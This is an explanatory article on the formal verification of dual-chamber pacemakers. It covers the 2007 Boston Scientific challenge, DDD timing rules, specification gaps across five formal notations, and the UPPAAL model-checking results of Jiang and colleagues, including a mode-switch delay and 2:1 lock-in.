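# What pacemaker verification shows about verifying systems with learned components

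## Pacemakers, formal verification and the 2007 challenge

A cardiac pacemaker is an implanted, battery-powered device that sends small electrical pulses to the heart when the heart's own beats come too slowly. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of the system allows, usually with a computer that checks or finds the proof. Researchers have applied formal verification to pacemakers since 2007, when the manufacturer Boston Scientific published the specification of one of its older models so that they could try their methods on a real device. A pacemaker suits that purpose well because its job is almost entirely timing, a newcomer can learn the rules in an hour, and a mistake in those rules can kill a patient.

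*Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, by Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, reports that the share of medical device recalls caused by software grew from 10% to 21% between 1996 and 2006. In the first half of 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration issued 23 recalls in its most serious class, and software defects caused at least six of them.

### How the heart times a beat

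A heartbeat starts as an electrical signal in the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue at the top of the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The signal spreads through both atria, which contract and push blood into the ventricles, the two lower chambers. The signal slows at the atrioventricular (AV) node, which gives the ventricles time to fill. Fast-conducting fibres then carry it through the ventricles, which pump the blood to the lungs and the body. The normal rate is 60 to 100 beats per minute, according to Merck Manuals' *Cardiac Conduction System*.

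Bradycardia is a heart rate that is too slow, and tachycardia is one that is too fast. Bradycardia has two main causes: the sinoatrial node fires too rarely, or its signal is delayed or blocked on the way to the ventricles. A pacemaker helps with either cause because heart muscle also responds to electrical pulses from a device. It doesn't help with tachycardia because it can only add beats.

A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle, and each lead both senses and paces. The software therefore handles four kinds of event: a natural beat in the atrium (AS, "atrial sense") or ventricle (VS, "ventricular sense"), and a pulse the device delivers to the atrium (AP, "atrial pace") or ventricle (VP, "ventricular pace"). A tutorial from the University of Pennsylvania summarizes the device's duties as keeping the heart from beating too slowly, never driving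 it too fast, and making the ventricles contract at a set interval after the atria.

### Pacing modes

Patients need different kinds of help, so pacemakers have many modes, which cardiologists name with short codes. The first letter gives the chamber the device paces and the second the chamber it senses: A for atrium, V for ventricle, D for both ("dual") and O for neither. The third letter gives the device's response to a sensed beat. I means the beat inhibits the pending pulse, T means it triggers a pulse, and O means the device does not respond. Two professional societies, one North American and one British, set up the code in 1987, according to NICE's *Appendix B Pacemaker nomenclature*. The current version is in the Heart Rhythm Society's *2002 NASPE Position Statement*, which the society reaffirmed in March 2023.

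VVI is the simplest useful example. The device senses the ventricle and paces it if no beat comes in time. In DDD mode it senses and paces both chambers. According to Merck Manuals' *Examples of Pacemaker Codes*, the final D means that a beat sensed in the ventricles inhibits a pulse, while a beat sensed in the atria triggers one in the ventricles after a delay. VDI mode also senses both chambers, but it paces only the ventricle, and an atrial beat no longer triggers a pulse. This makes it a sensible fallback when the atria beat too fast, because the ventricles stop following them. Jiang's group uses VDI this way in its model. Boston Scientific's *PACEMAKER System Specification* (2007) doesn't include VDI, and its device falls back to VVIR instead, which is VVI with a rate adjusted to the patient's movement using an accelerometer.

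### One heartbeat in DDD mode

Boston Scientific's nominal settings are a lower rate of 60 pulses per minute, an upper rate of 120, and an AV delay, or atrioventricular interval (AVI), of 150 milliseconds (ms). The two rates correspond to a lower rate interval (LRI) of 1,000 ms and an upper rate interval (URI) of 500 ms. A clock starts at zero when a ventricular event occurs, whether sensed or paced.

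For the next 320 ms, the ventricular refractory period (VRP), signals on the ventricular lead have no effect on pacing. The electrical trace of a beat outlasts the beat, so without the VRP the device could count one beat twice. A similar window, the post-ventricular atrial refractory period (PVARP), covers the atrial lead for 250 ms, because a ventricular beat can show up there too, sometimes by travelling backwards into the atrium.

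The device counts an atrial beat only if it comes at least 250 ms after a ventricular event. If none has come by 850 ms, the device paces the atrium. That figure is the lower rate interval (LRI) of 1,000 ms minus the AV delay (AVI) of 150 ms, so it leaves one AV delay before the ventricle must be paced. The ventricular lead can pick up the atrial pulse, though, and a device that mistook it for a ventricular beat would withhold a pulse the patient needs. To prevent this, the device switches ventricular sensing off for 40 ms after the atrial pulse, a window called blanking. The University of Pennsylvania tutorial points out that a longer window can also be dangerous, because the device could miss a real ventricular beat and deliver its next pulse while the ventricles are still recovering electrically.

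From 890 ms the device senses the ventricle again. If the natural signal gets through the AV node and the ventricle beats at 970 ms, the device cancels its pulse. If no beat has come by 1,000 ms, the device paces the ventricle. The clock returns to zero in both cases.

An atrium that beats on its own shortens this cycle. An atrial beat at 700 ms starts the AVI, so the ventricular pulse is due at 850 ms. After a beat at 300 ms, the pulse would be due at 450 ms, earlier than the URI allows, so the device holds it until 500 ms. A beat at 200 ms falls inside the PVARP and starts no timer.

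Besides capping the ventricular rate, the URI prevents it from dropping suddenly when the atrium speeds up. The device ignores atrial beats during both the AVI and the PVARP, which here total 400 ms in each cycle. Without a URI, ventricular pacing would follow the atrium up to 60,000 / 400 = 150 beats per minute. Just above that rate, the device would miss every second atrial beat and the ventricular rate would halve. A URI longer than 400 ms avoids this by making the device lengthen the AV delay.

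Researchers do not all use the same numbers. The model by Jiang and colleagues has the same timers with several other settings, and a different blanking period:

| Timer | Starts at | Boston Scientific, nominal | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRI | ventricular event | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
| AVI | atrial event | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| URI | ventricular event | 500 ms | 400 ms |
| VRP | ventricular event | 320 ms | 150 ms |
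| PVARP | ventricular event | 250 ms | 100 ms |
| Blanking of the ventricular lead | atrial pulse | 40 ms | none |
| Blanking of the atrial lead | ventricular event | none | 50 ms |

Both columns time the cycle from ventricular events, whereas modern dual-chamber pacemakers in DDD mode typically keep the interval between atrial events fixed, according to the case report *Rapid atrial pacing above the maximum sensor rate*.

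### What a proof needs

A tester can feed a pacemaker many sequences of heartbeats and check the pulses it produces, but can never try every sequence. A proof can cover all of them, but it needs a model of the system, a precisely written property, and a model of the environment, which for a pacemaker is the heart. The claim depends on all three. Logicians write it as H ∥ P ⊨ φ, which means that when the heart model H and the pacemaker model P run side by side, every possible run satisfies the property φ.

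The environment is the easiest part to neglect. Woodcock and Banach recall in *The Verification Grand Challenge* that the Mars Polar Lander was lost because the jolt of a landing leg unfolding set a bit that meant "landed", and the engines shut off too early. A pacemaker's environment is the heart. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues explain in *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement* that the heart model has to be detailed enough to express physiological requirements, yet general enough to cover every input the device could receive.

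Timed automata, which are state machines with clocks whose transitions depend on how much time has passed, are a common way to write such models. In the pacemaker model by Jiang's group, the automaton for the LRI has a single clock. A ventricular event resets the clock to zero, and if it reaches 850 ms with no atrial beat, the automaton sends an AP. Four more automata handle the AVI, the URI and the two refractory periods, and two others represent the atrium and ventricle. All seven run at once and exchange signals. For quantities that change continuously, such as voltage, *Continuous-time Models for System Design and Analysis* by Alur, Giacobbe and colleagues uses hybrid automata, which add variables that follow differential equations.

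Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for one that breaks the property. A clock can take infinitely many values, but the checker groups together those that make no difference to what can happen next, leaving a finite number of cases. In the model checker UPPAAL, the lower rate requirement is written A[] (Pvv.two_a imply Pvv.t ≤ TLRI). A[] means "in every run, at every moment", and Pvv is a small extra automaton that measures the time t from one ventricular event to the next. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, the exact sequence of events that breaks it. Much of the method's appeal is that an engineer can replay this sequence. Its weakness is the number of cases. Jiang's group checked one combination of settings, but just five of Boston Scientific's settings (the two rate limits, the AV delay, the VRP and the PVARP) allow about 50 million,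 some of them nonsensical.

Theorem proving can treat the settings as unknowns. A person works out the argument, and a program called a theorem prover checks each step and fills in the routine ones. The argument usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no event can make false. An invariant for the lower rate rule could use t, the time since the last ventricular event. While the device waits for an atrial event, t is at most LRI − AVI, because at that point the device paces the atrium itself. While the AVI runs, t plus the time left on the AVI is at most LRI. So the ventricular pulse comes by LRI at the latest, and if the URI delays it, it still comes in time provided URI ≤ LRI. The argument works for every sensible setting, but somebody has to find the invariant, which takes effort.

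Refinement connects a simple model to a detailed one. The designer first describes what the system should do, then how it does it, and proves that the detailed model never does anything the simple one rules out. The standard example in this community is Mondex, a smartcard electronic purse developed by the British bank NatWest. In the simple model, money either moves instantly from card to card or is lost in transit. In the detailed model, the cards exchange a series of messages. The original developers proved the link by hand, and in doing the formal work they found and fixed a flaw in a secondary protocol. Jim Woodcock and Leo Freitas later checked that proof with a theorem prover. This took them weeks and revealed small gaps that people had missed, but the overall argument was sound. For a pacemaker, the simple model might contain only the rule that a ventricular event occurs at least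 once per LRI, with the timers added at the next level down and the program code below that.

### Why a neural network is different

All of this assumes a program made of rules. A neural network is instead a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the voltage on a lead over the past few seconds. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function such as max(0, s), which turns negative values into zero. The results go to another layer, which does the same with its own weights. The weights are set by a training program, not by hand. The program starts with random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples or scores its behaviour in a simulation, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the result.

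The code of such a network does not help an engineer check its behaviour, because it is a short loop of multiplications and additions, much the same for a network that recognises heartbeats as for one that sorts photographs. The weights, of which there may be thousands or billions, determine what the network does. In ordinary pacemaker software, an engineer can find the line that paces the atrium after 850 ms and compare it with the requirement. A trained network that behaves identically need not contain the number 850 anywhere, and changing one weight can alter its response to many different rhythms. The network is still an exact function, so proofs about it are possible, but they have to work on the arithmetic, without the rules and intentions that a human author would have left in the code.

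### The challenge

Boston Scientific's document is dated 3 January 2007. Wassyng, Lawford and Hatcliff (2013), in *The Educational Value of Grand Challenge Problems*, describe it as a "sanitized requirements document for a 10 year old pacemaker" and say the company released it through Brian Larson. It has 35 pages of ordinary English and tables. Kim, in *The Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*, counts 23 modes in it, including Off and four temporary settings without pacing. The company limited the document to academic use and disclaimed its safety, efficacy and fitness for any purpose.

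The Software Quality Research Laboratory (SQRL) at McMaster University in Canada managed the challenge, which was the first issued by the Software Certification Consortium. The challenge was also part of the Verified Software Grand Challenge, an international programme that planned to spend 15 years building a common theory, a set of tools and a public collection of verified programs. According to GC6's *Pilot Projects* (2007), a page on the programme's website, a good test case is complex enough that testing and code review cannot establish its correctness, simple enough that a dedicated team could finish it in two or three years, and important beyond the verification community. Mondex was the first such case, and a file system for flash memory was the second. By December 2007, GC6's *Pacemaker* (2007) listed the pacemaker as a pilot project too.

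According to SQRL's *Pacemaker Formal Methods Challenge*, entrants could submit anything from a formal requirements document to complete software for a specified microcontroller. The lab planned workshops and a mock licensing process, partly to compare entries more objectively. A student design class at the University of Minnesota, working with Larson, designed a reference circuit board, and Mark Lawford of McMaster had 50 modified units made and sold them. Some teams aimed to cover the whole development process. The University of Pennsylvania's *Pacemaker Challenge* project, for example, set out to get from the informal requirements to a working prototype with an assurance case, a structured argument that the device is safe.

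By 2013 more than ten institutions were taking part, but the organisers had mixed feelings about the result. Wassyng and colleagues judged that the challenge was "not focussed enough" and that this had hurt it. By their own definition, people working on a grand challenge must be able to tell when they have met it, but this one accepted anything from a requirements document to a finished device, so it had no obvious end point. They had also found that such a challenge "does not run itself". The challenge also found an unexpected use in teaching. McMaster built courses around the pacemaker, and in one of them third-year students received formal requirements for VVI mode and had to design, implement and test it. Four groups took on the pacemaker in a student contest at a software engineering conference, and one won the prize for best use of formal methods.

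In February 2014 Dominique Méry, Bernhard Schätz and Alan Wassyng held a five-day seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Dagstuhl's *The Pacemaker Challenge* (Méry, Schätz and Wassyng, 2014) lists the topics as certification, model-based development, the peculiarities of medicine, tools, and how to get methods into practice. One question under certification was how "unspecified environmental assumptions" affect the final product, the same problem the Mars lander had. The organisers wanted to bring together researchers, regulators and medical practitioners, and they promised two publications, a comparison of the entries against a shared catalogue of criteria and a joint book. *The Pacemaker Challenge* reports a more modest main outcome, an exchange of information between groups and "the project of a book". The 24 listed participants came mostly from universities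 and research institutes, with a few from software and engineering firms, and none was affiliated with a regulator or a pacemaker manufacturer.

Despite their differences, the entrants all worked with requirements and programs written by people, so each timer in the code could be traced to a sentence in the specification. Researchers now also train neural networks to recognise heart rhythms and decide when to pace. When such a network takes over part of the device, which steps of the pacemaker method still work, and what must replace those that do not?

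## Turning written requirements into mathematics

The pacemaker teams began by rewriting Boston Scientific's requirements in a notation with a fixed meaning, because a computer cannot check a proof about a sentence in English. This takes judgment. Even the lower rate requirement, one of the simplest, has several readings, and a proof covers only the one the team chose when writing the formula.

### The lower rate requirement, word by word

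A pacemaker must not let the heart beat more slowly than a programmed limit. *A PVS-Simulink Integrated Environment for Model-Based Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bernardeschi, Domenici and Masci, 2017) defines the corresponding interval, the lower rate interval (LRI), as the "maximum allowable separation between ventricular events". This definition leaves a good deal unspecified, although it sounds exact.

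It isn't obvious which chamber the lower rate requirement covers. Poppleton and Rezazadeh's *Modelling the Pacemaker in Event-B* defines the lower rate interval (LRI) by ventricular beats, but in its model of AAI mode an atrial event starts the interval, because an AAI device receives no signal from the ventricles. Such a device can meet the requirement while the AV node blocks every signal and the ventricles barely beat. Sharma's *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013) gives one formula for each chamber and omits combinations that make no sense, such as a ventricular limit for an AOO device, which paces only the atrium, in a heart with no beats of its own.

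Formal versions of the lower rate limit differ on whether natural beats count toward it. Sharma's formula requires the "rate of pacing" to stay above the limit. Read literally, the formula is violated by a healthy heart at 70 beats per minute, because the device then withholds every pulse and its pacing rate is zero. Jiang's group counts both sensed and paced events, which is surely the point of the requirement.

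The events a pacemaker records can also differ from the heart's actual contractions. Electrical interference can register as a ventricular sense (VS), and a ventricular pace (VP) can fail to make the muscle contract. A formula about VS and VP can therefore hold even when the ventricles are not contracting.

Mode changes are the hardest part to formalize. If a doctor switches a device from AAI to VVI, the new mode needs the time since the last ventricular event, which the old mode never recorded. If the clock starts from zero at the switch, a ventricle that last beat 900 ms earlier may wait another 1,000 ms, nearly two seconds in all. Pacing at once avoids the wait, but the pulse could land while the ventricles are still recovering from a natural beat. Changing the rate causes a similar problem. Going from 50 to 75 pulses per minute shortens the LRI from 1,200 to 800 ms, and if 900 ms have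 already passed, the device has violated the new limit before it could act.

Once somebody has settled these points, the formula is short. Let V stand for a ventricular event, sensed or paced. A natural first attempt is to require that any two consecutive events lie at most one LRI apart. Unfortunately, a device that paces once and then dies satisfies this, because there is no second event and so no pair to measure. A better version is:

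□(V → ◇≤LRI V)

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some later moment, at most LRI away". A dead device now breaks the rule. To allow for mode changes, let M mean that the device is in a mode that paces the ventricle, and C that the mode or the rate setting changes at this moment:

□(V ∧ M → ◇≤LRI (V ∨ C))

□(C ∧ M → ◇≤LRI (V ∨ C))

The second line restarts the clock at every change, so it permits the wait of nearly two seconds, and several changes in quick succession could lengthen the wait further. A cardiologist would need to decide whether that is acceptable, but nothing in the English sentence indicated that this decision was needed.

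### Five notations

Gomes and Oliveira wrote their model in Z, a notation based on set theory. A Z model lists a system's variables and the constraints on them, and describes each operation as a relation between the variables' values before and after it. According to Poppleton and Rezazadeh, the pacemaker model defines the pulse generator, the sensor, the timing and the battery, all at one level of detail. Gomes and Oliveira used a theorem prover to show that the model has a valid initial state and that every operation has a defined result in every state. Z makes such properties easy to state, but it has no built-in notion of time, so a timer is an ordinary variable. Sharma points out that the model leaves out rate-controlled pacing and hysteresis, a feature that makes the device wait longer after a natural beat than after a paced one, to give the heart's own rhythm a chance to continue.

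A different strength of the Vienna Development Method (VDM) is that its models can run like programs. In *PacemakerSeqPP*, Macedo traces the VDM pacemaker to an October 2007 master's thesis at Minho University in Portugal, nine months after the date on Boston Scientific's document. Macedo, Larsen and Fitzgerald developed it from an abstract model into a sequential one, then a concurrent one, and finally a distributed real-time one. The work covers eight modes. The team checked it by running scenarios, such as one where the heart produces no beats and the pulses must come at the right times. Engineers get a working model early this way, but each scenario shows only how the model behaves in that one case. The team did not prove that each model in the series conforms to the one before it.

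Event-B is built around that link. Each model consists of variables, events that change them, and invariants that every event must preserve. A more detailed model must refine the simpler one, and the Rodin toolkit works out what must be proved and proves much of it automatically. Méry and Singh used Event-B to develop the pacemaker one mode at a time, starting from timing, sensing and pacing. In *Formalizing the Cardiac Pacemaker Resynchronization Therapy*, Singh, Lawford and colleagues (2015) later applied that experience to a harder device, a pacemaker that stimulates both ventricles. They proved that its timing and safety properties were consistent, then checked its behaviour with a model checker.

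Poppleton and Rezazadeh started with a simpler model of AAI, which has just three states (refractory, monitoring and pacing) and doesn't specify when to pace. A second model adds the sensing of natural beats, and a third adds time, with a clock that can jump forward but never past the next deadline. Much of the work carries over between modes. For example, renaming a few parts turns AAI into VVI, and VDD combines a ventricular machine with an atrial machine that doesn't pace. They modelled five modes this way and proved every statement that Rodin required.

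That is weaker than it sounds, because the invariants printed for AAI mostly fix the types of the variables, for example that a flag is either true or false. None requires a beat once per LRI. The timed model has two general settings, a refractory period and an alert period, and Poppleton and Rezazadeh suggest setting these to the VRP and the LRI in VVI mode. But the alert period begins only when the refractory period ends. With the nominal VRP of 320 ms and LRI of 1,000 ms, the pulse would come 1,320 ms after the last beat, or about 45 times a minute instead of 60. The alert period should be the LRI minus the VRP, which is 680 ms. The printed invariants hold with either alert period, so proving them would not reveal the mistake.

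Bernardeschi and colleagues wanted a model they could both run and reason about. They described a dual-chamber pacemaker in the language of PVS, a theorem prover, and connected it to an existing heart model in Simulink, a tool for simulating systems that change continuously. The heart model has more than 200 functional blocks, and they judged that they could not translate it into a formal language in a reasonable time. So the two models exchange signals every 4 ms of simulated time. In one run of about 16 seconds, the heart model produced eight ventricular beats on its own and sixteen with the pacemaker attached.

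Bernardeschi and colleagues prove modest properties of the pacemaker alone. One lemma states that whenever the timer for the LRI triggers an atrial pulse, it returns to its waiting state with its clock at zero. Another group of lemmas shows that no other event can occur while an atrial pulse is due. They do not prove the property a patient would care about, that the device restores the correct rate in any bradycardic episode. Proving it would require assumptions about the heart, which they left to later work, so for now the evidence for it comes from simulation.

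Sharma's SPIN model is the broadest of the five. SPIN is a model checker for programs with several processes running at once, and Sharma wrote a separate process for each of the heart, the sensor, the accelerometer, the rate controller and the pulse generator. SPIN's property language, linear temporal logic, can express "always" and "eventually" but not "within 150 ms", so another process counts time and the formulas compare the counts. Sharma checked ten properties, written as 18 formulas, on three versions of the model. The search for deadlocks covered 392,716 states in the sequential version and over 125 million in the distributed one. Sharma then used 16 translation rules to turn the model into C code, and checked the properties again in SPIN with pieces of that code in place of the model.

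| Notation and team | Modes | Proved or exhaustively checked | Only run or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z: Gomes and Oliveira | none with rate control or hysteresis | valid initial state; a result for every operation in every state | generated code |
| VDM: Macedo, Larsen and Fitzgerald | eight | nothing | chosen scenarios |
| Event-B: Poppleton and Rezazadeh | AAI, VVI, VDD, DVI, DDD | invariants and refinement steps | nothing |
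| PVS: Bernardeschi and colleagues | one dual-chamber mode | small lemmas about the device | device and heart together |
| SPIN: Sharma | 18 modelled, results printed for ten | ten timing and mode properties | C code on recorded pulse sequences |

### Three kinds of specification gap

A specification gap is a difference between what the written property requires and what the patient needs. The requirement's text may be ambiguous, omit a case, or lead to a property that is precise but wrong for the patient. Proof helps a lot with omitted cases, a little with ambiguity, and hardly at all with precise but wrong properties.

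Sharma found the document inconsistent about the response factor, a setting that determines how strongly the pacing rate follows the patient's movement, and unclear about hysteresis. Sharma used other teams' papers to help resolve these ambiguities. In the resulting model, the device waits for a minimum time plus the response factor times a fixed increment, and hysteresis sets the factor to its maximum. This design may be sensible, but it is Sharma's interpretation. SPIN can show that the model follows that interpretation, but it can't determine whether Boston Scientific intended it.

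Translating a requirement into a formula exposes ambiguity because the writer has to choose one reading. Proof can catch a bad choice only if the chosen reading is impossible to satisfy. If both readings are achievable, either can be proved. For example, Bernardeschi and colleagues define the upper rate interval (URI) as the minimum time between atrial events, but the rule they model measures it from the last ventricular event. No pacemaker could satisfy the first version, because a pacemaker cannot stop the atria from beating on their own. Anyone who tried to prove it with a realistic heart model would soon get a counterexample with two natural beats in quick succession.

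Another way to deal with ambiguity is to use an interpretation from someone close to the original document. Brian Larson, through whom Boston Scientific had released the pacemaker specification, published a mathematical interpretation of it seven years later in *Formal semantics for the PACEMAKER system specification* (Larson, 2014). Other teams can compare their own readings with his.

Proof is much better suited to finding missing cases. The Z proof does this by checking that every operation has a result in every state. PVS does something similar automatically, checking that the conditions in a definition cover every possibility and don't overlap. Model checking finds cases that arise when several parts act at once. In Sharma's distributed model, the pulse generator and the rate controller could interfere with each other, depending on which acted first, and the AV delay could then exceed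 its limit. Sharma fixed this by synchronising the two processes.

However, these checks only cover situations the model can express. A real sensor takes time to detect a pulse, and the rest of the device should do nothing in the meantime. Sharma's simulated heart left out this delay, and several bugs in the refractory periods appeared only when Sharma replaced the simulated heart with recorded sequences of timed pulses.

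A conflict between two requirements can stay hidden for the same reason. Sharma's formula for the AV delay requires the time from an atrial event to a ventricular event to always be shorter than the fixed AV delay. But after an early atrial beat, the URI can hold the ventricular pulse back for longer than that, as it did for the beat at 300 ms in the DDD example. A device that respects the upper rate must then violate the AV delay formula. The formula needs an exception like the one in the rule modelled by Bernardeschi and colleagues. In all four heart behaviours simulated in Sharma's model, the atrium beats only after the normal interval, so an early atrial beat never occurs and SPIN doesn't detect the conflict.

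The third kind of gap, a precise property that is wrong for the patient, is the most worrying because a successful proof makes the property look more trustworthy. The refractory period is meant to stop a pacemaker from counting the same beat twice, but Sharma's refractory formula only requires a minimum time between a sensed beat and the next pulse. A device could count the same beat at 0 and again at 50 ms, deliver a pulse one second later, and still satisfy the formula.

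A property can also match the document exactly and still miss a problem. In pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, the device itself keeps the heart beating too fast. Suppose a ventricular pulse travels backwards and reaches the atrium after 300 ms. The PVARP ended at 250 ms, so the device mistakes the signal for a natural atrial beat and starts the AVI. The next ventricular pulse would be due at 450 ms, but the URI delays it to 500 ms, and that pulse travels backwards too. The patient's heart now beats 120 times a minute at rest, possibly for hours. The device still meets every timing requirement, because no two ventricular events are more than 1,000 ms apart, no pulse comes too early, and every atrial signal gets its ventricular response as soon as the URI allows.

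Jiang and colleagues examined two clinical cases of this condition and verified the algorithms that pacemakers use to correct it. Formal methods can therefore deal with the condition, but no proof about the original timing rules would have revealed it. Cardiologists first had to recognise it, someone had to write a property that rules it out, and the heart model had to allow signals to travel backwards.

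People find this kind of gap through validation, which means watching what the model does and checking whether it is what people wanted. Pacemaker researchers seem to have done little of it. For her doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Model-based Development of Programmable Electronic Medical Systems (PEMS)* (2016), Bonfanti searched four databases for literature up to 2016 and kept 71 of 328 entries after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. Thirteen of the 71 papers concern pacemakers. Of these, eleven build a model, eight verify one, three generate code, only two validate a model and none deals with certification. *A systematic literature review of the use of formal methods* (Bonfanti, Gargantini and Mashkoor, 2018) surveys work on medical software in general.

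The totals are too low because most of the searches covered only titles. For instance, the thesis omits pacemaker work in VDM and SPIN. The VDM team relied on validation, so a complete count might narrow the difference between eight and two, although the VDM work alone would not eliminate it.

Despite their disagreements, the teams could translate the requirements into mathematics because the requirements concern only four kinds of discrete event, a mode and a handful of clocks. A person can list the possible readings of a requirement in those terms, as with the lower rate, and ask a doctor to choose. The formulas don't have to define what a heartbeat looks like, because the sensing circuit has already turned the voltage on the lead into an AS or a VS by the time the rules apply.

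## Checking the pacing rules against every sequence of heartbeats

Once the requirements are formulas about events and clocks, a model checker can check the pacing rules against every possible timing of heartbeats. The value of this check depends on which timings the heart model allows. Sharma's simulated heart, for instance, never produced an early atrial beat. In their 2012 study, Jiang and colleagues let the model heart beat at any moment and used UPPAAL to search everything that could follow. Their basic pacemaker passed, but when they added a feature that commercial pacemakers have, the search found two faults.

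### Five timers and an unpredictable heart

The pacemaker model has five timer automata, with the LRI set to 1,000 ms, the AVI to 150 ms and the URI to 400 ms.

The VRP and PVARP automata filter the heart's raw signals, and the PVARP automaton does so in two stages. During the blanking period, which is the first 50 ms after a ventricular event, it ignores atrial beats. From 50 to 100 ms, it records them but starts no timer. After 100 ms, it treats them as ordinary AS events.

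The other three automata control when the pacemaker paces, and none of them enforces the lower rate alone. The LRI automaton times the 850 ms from a ventricular event to an atrial pulse, and the AVI automaton times the 150 ms from an atrial event to a ventricular pulse. These two intervals add up to the full LRI of 1,000 ms. The URI automaton supplies the clock that the AVI automaton uses to determine when to hold a pulse back.

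The random heart model of Jiang and colleagues has one automaton for each heart chamber. After every beat, natural or paced, the automaton waits for any time between a minimum and a maximum, then beats again. Despite its name, the model contains no probabilities, and UPPAAL checks every wait the bounds allow. With bounds of zero and infinity, the atrium may beat twice within a millisecond or never beat again, so the model covers every input the pacemaker could receive. A real heart produces only some of these inputs, so a rule that holds in every run with the random heart also holds for every patient, provided that the device behaves like its model.

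Because the model is so general, a counterexample may be a false alarm. The model's two chambers are unconnected, and many of its rhythms could not occur in a living person. For questions about a particular heart condition, the researchers narrow the model's bounds.

### The two rate limits

The lower rate property limits the gap between ventricular events to 1,000 ms. The upper rate property requires every ventricular pulse to come at least 400 ms after the previous ventricular event. It restricts only pulses, not natural beats. In UPPAAL, with PURI_test as the automaton that measures the interval, it reads:

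A[] (PURI_test.interval imply PURI_test.t ≥ TURI)

UPPAAL found no run that breaks either property. The basic device never waits too long or paces too soon, however oddly the heart behaves.

Jiang and colleagues chose these two requirements because any pacemaker must meet them in any heart. That also makes them easy to meet. A device that ignored the atrium and paced the ventricle 500 ms after every ventricular event would meet both, yet it would keep a sleeping patient's heart at 120 beats per minute or more.

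### A late pulse after a mode switch

In supraventricular tachycardia, the atria beat much too fast. The AV node normally protects the ventricles, because it needs time to recover after each signal and blocks those that come too soon. In an example from the 2012 study, only every third atrial beat gets through, so the ventricles keep a normal rate. A pacemaker in DDD mode undoes this protection because it paces the ventricle after the atrial beats it senses. It acts as a second connection between the chambers and recovers much faster than the AV node.

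To confirm the problem, Jiang and colleagues set the ventricle to beat by itself every 500 to 800 ms, a safe rate that needs no pacing. They then used UPPAAL to check whether there is an endless run in which ventricular events are never more than 400 ms apart, and found that there is. The device may not pace less than 400 ms after a ventricular event, and the ventricle doesn't beat by itself before 500 ms, so the pacemaker must be causing every beat in this run at exactly 400 ms intervals, or 150 beats per minute.

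Commercial pacemakers deal with this by switching modes. In Boston Scientific's version, a counter goes up by one when two atrial events are less than 350 ms apart (a rate of about 170 per minute) and down by one when they are further apart. When the counter reaches eight, the device waits for eight ventricular events. If the counter is still above zero after that, the device switches to VDI mode, in which the ventricle no longer follows the atrium. The device returns to DDD once the counter falls to zero. Jiang and colleagues added these rules to their model and gave the LRI and AVI automata a second version for VDI. The two versions share clocks so that a switch would not lose an interval that was already running.

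The upper rate property still held, but the lower rate property failed. In VDI mode, the LRI automaton paces the ventricle 1,000 ms after the last ventricular event. In DDD mode, the AVI automaton paces it instead, counting from an atrial event. Suppose the device is in VDI, the ventricle last beat at 0 ms, and an atrial beat at 950 ms brings the counter to zero. The device returns to DDD and drops the pulse that was due at 1,000 ms. The AVI automaton starts counting at 950 ms and paces 150 ms later, at 1,100 ms. An atrial beat at 850 ms would cause no delay, but one just before 1,000 ms would delay the pulse to almost 1,150 ms, a rate of about 52 beats per minute instead of 60.

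This cannot happen to a device that stays in DDD, because it paces the atrium at 850 ms if it has sensed no atrial event, so the AVI always starts by then. This pacing maintains the invariant for the lower rate rule, which is that the time since the last ventricular event is at most LRI − AVI while the device waits for an atrial event. VDI mode never paces the atrium, so the device can enter DDD with the invariant already broken. Sharing the clocks did not prevent this because, although every clock had the right value, the deadline had moved from one clock to another.

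A single beat that comes 150 ms late would hardly harm anyone, and it may not break the requirement. The lower rate formula with an exception for mode changes would allow it, because that formula restarts the clock at every switch. The formula that Jiang and colleagues used has no such exception and would rule it out. The repair isn't obvious either. If the device kept the 1,000 ms deadline running in both modes, the ventricular pulse would come only 50 ms after the atrial beat at 950 ms, leaving the ventricles little time to fill.

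Adding a feature to a device can invalidate what was proved about it. This happened to the basic pacemaker's proof of its lower rate when the team added a feature meant to prevent a fast heartbeat. When the same team added an algorithm against pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, both properties still held, but nobody could know that without running the whole check again.

### The atrial beat that blanking hides

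Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the mode switch works. It should have made an endless run at 150 beats per minute impossible, but UPPAAL still found one. They then restricted the atrium to intervals of 100 to 200 ms. These are all well under 350 ms, so the device should eventually switch to VDI in every run, but UPPAAL found a run in which it never does.

The cause is the blanking period. The following example uses the study's settings and an atrium that beats every 200 ms:

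| Time | Event | Effect on the device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | ventricular pulse | starts 50 ms of blanking |
| 20 ms | atrial beat | none, hidden by blanking |
| 220 ms | atrial beat | starts the AVI |
| 370 ms | AVI ends | URI still running, so the device holds the pulse |
| 400 ms | ventricular pulse | starts 50 ms of blanking |
| 420 ms | atrial beat | none, hidden by blanking |
| 620 ms | atrial beat | starts the AVI; 400 ms since the last atrial beat the device saw |

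The cycle then repeats. The pulses that drive the ventricle too fast also start the blanking period, in which the device misses a beat. It therefore measures two intervals of 200 ms as one of 400 ms, which is above the threshold, so the counter stays at zero.

Cardiologists call this failure "2:1 lock-in". *Mode switching failure during atrial flutter* reports that seven of 134 patients with mode-switching pacemakers (5.2%) had sustained rapid pacing because the device failed to switch during atrial flutter, a fast and regular atrial rhythm. The study gives three conditions for lock-in. The AV delay plus the blanking period must be longer than the time between atrial beats, so that the next beat arrives before blanking ends. The rate that triggers the switch and the highest rate at which the device follows the atrium must both be more than half the atrial rate.

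In the example, the URI stretches the AV delay to 180 ms, and 180 + 50 is more than 200. The trigger rate of about 170 is more than half the atrial rate of 300. The highest tracking rate, 150, is exactly half, so the example is borderline. If the atrium beat slightly faster, the beats would drift out of the blanking period.

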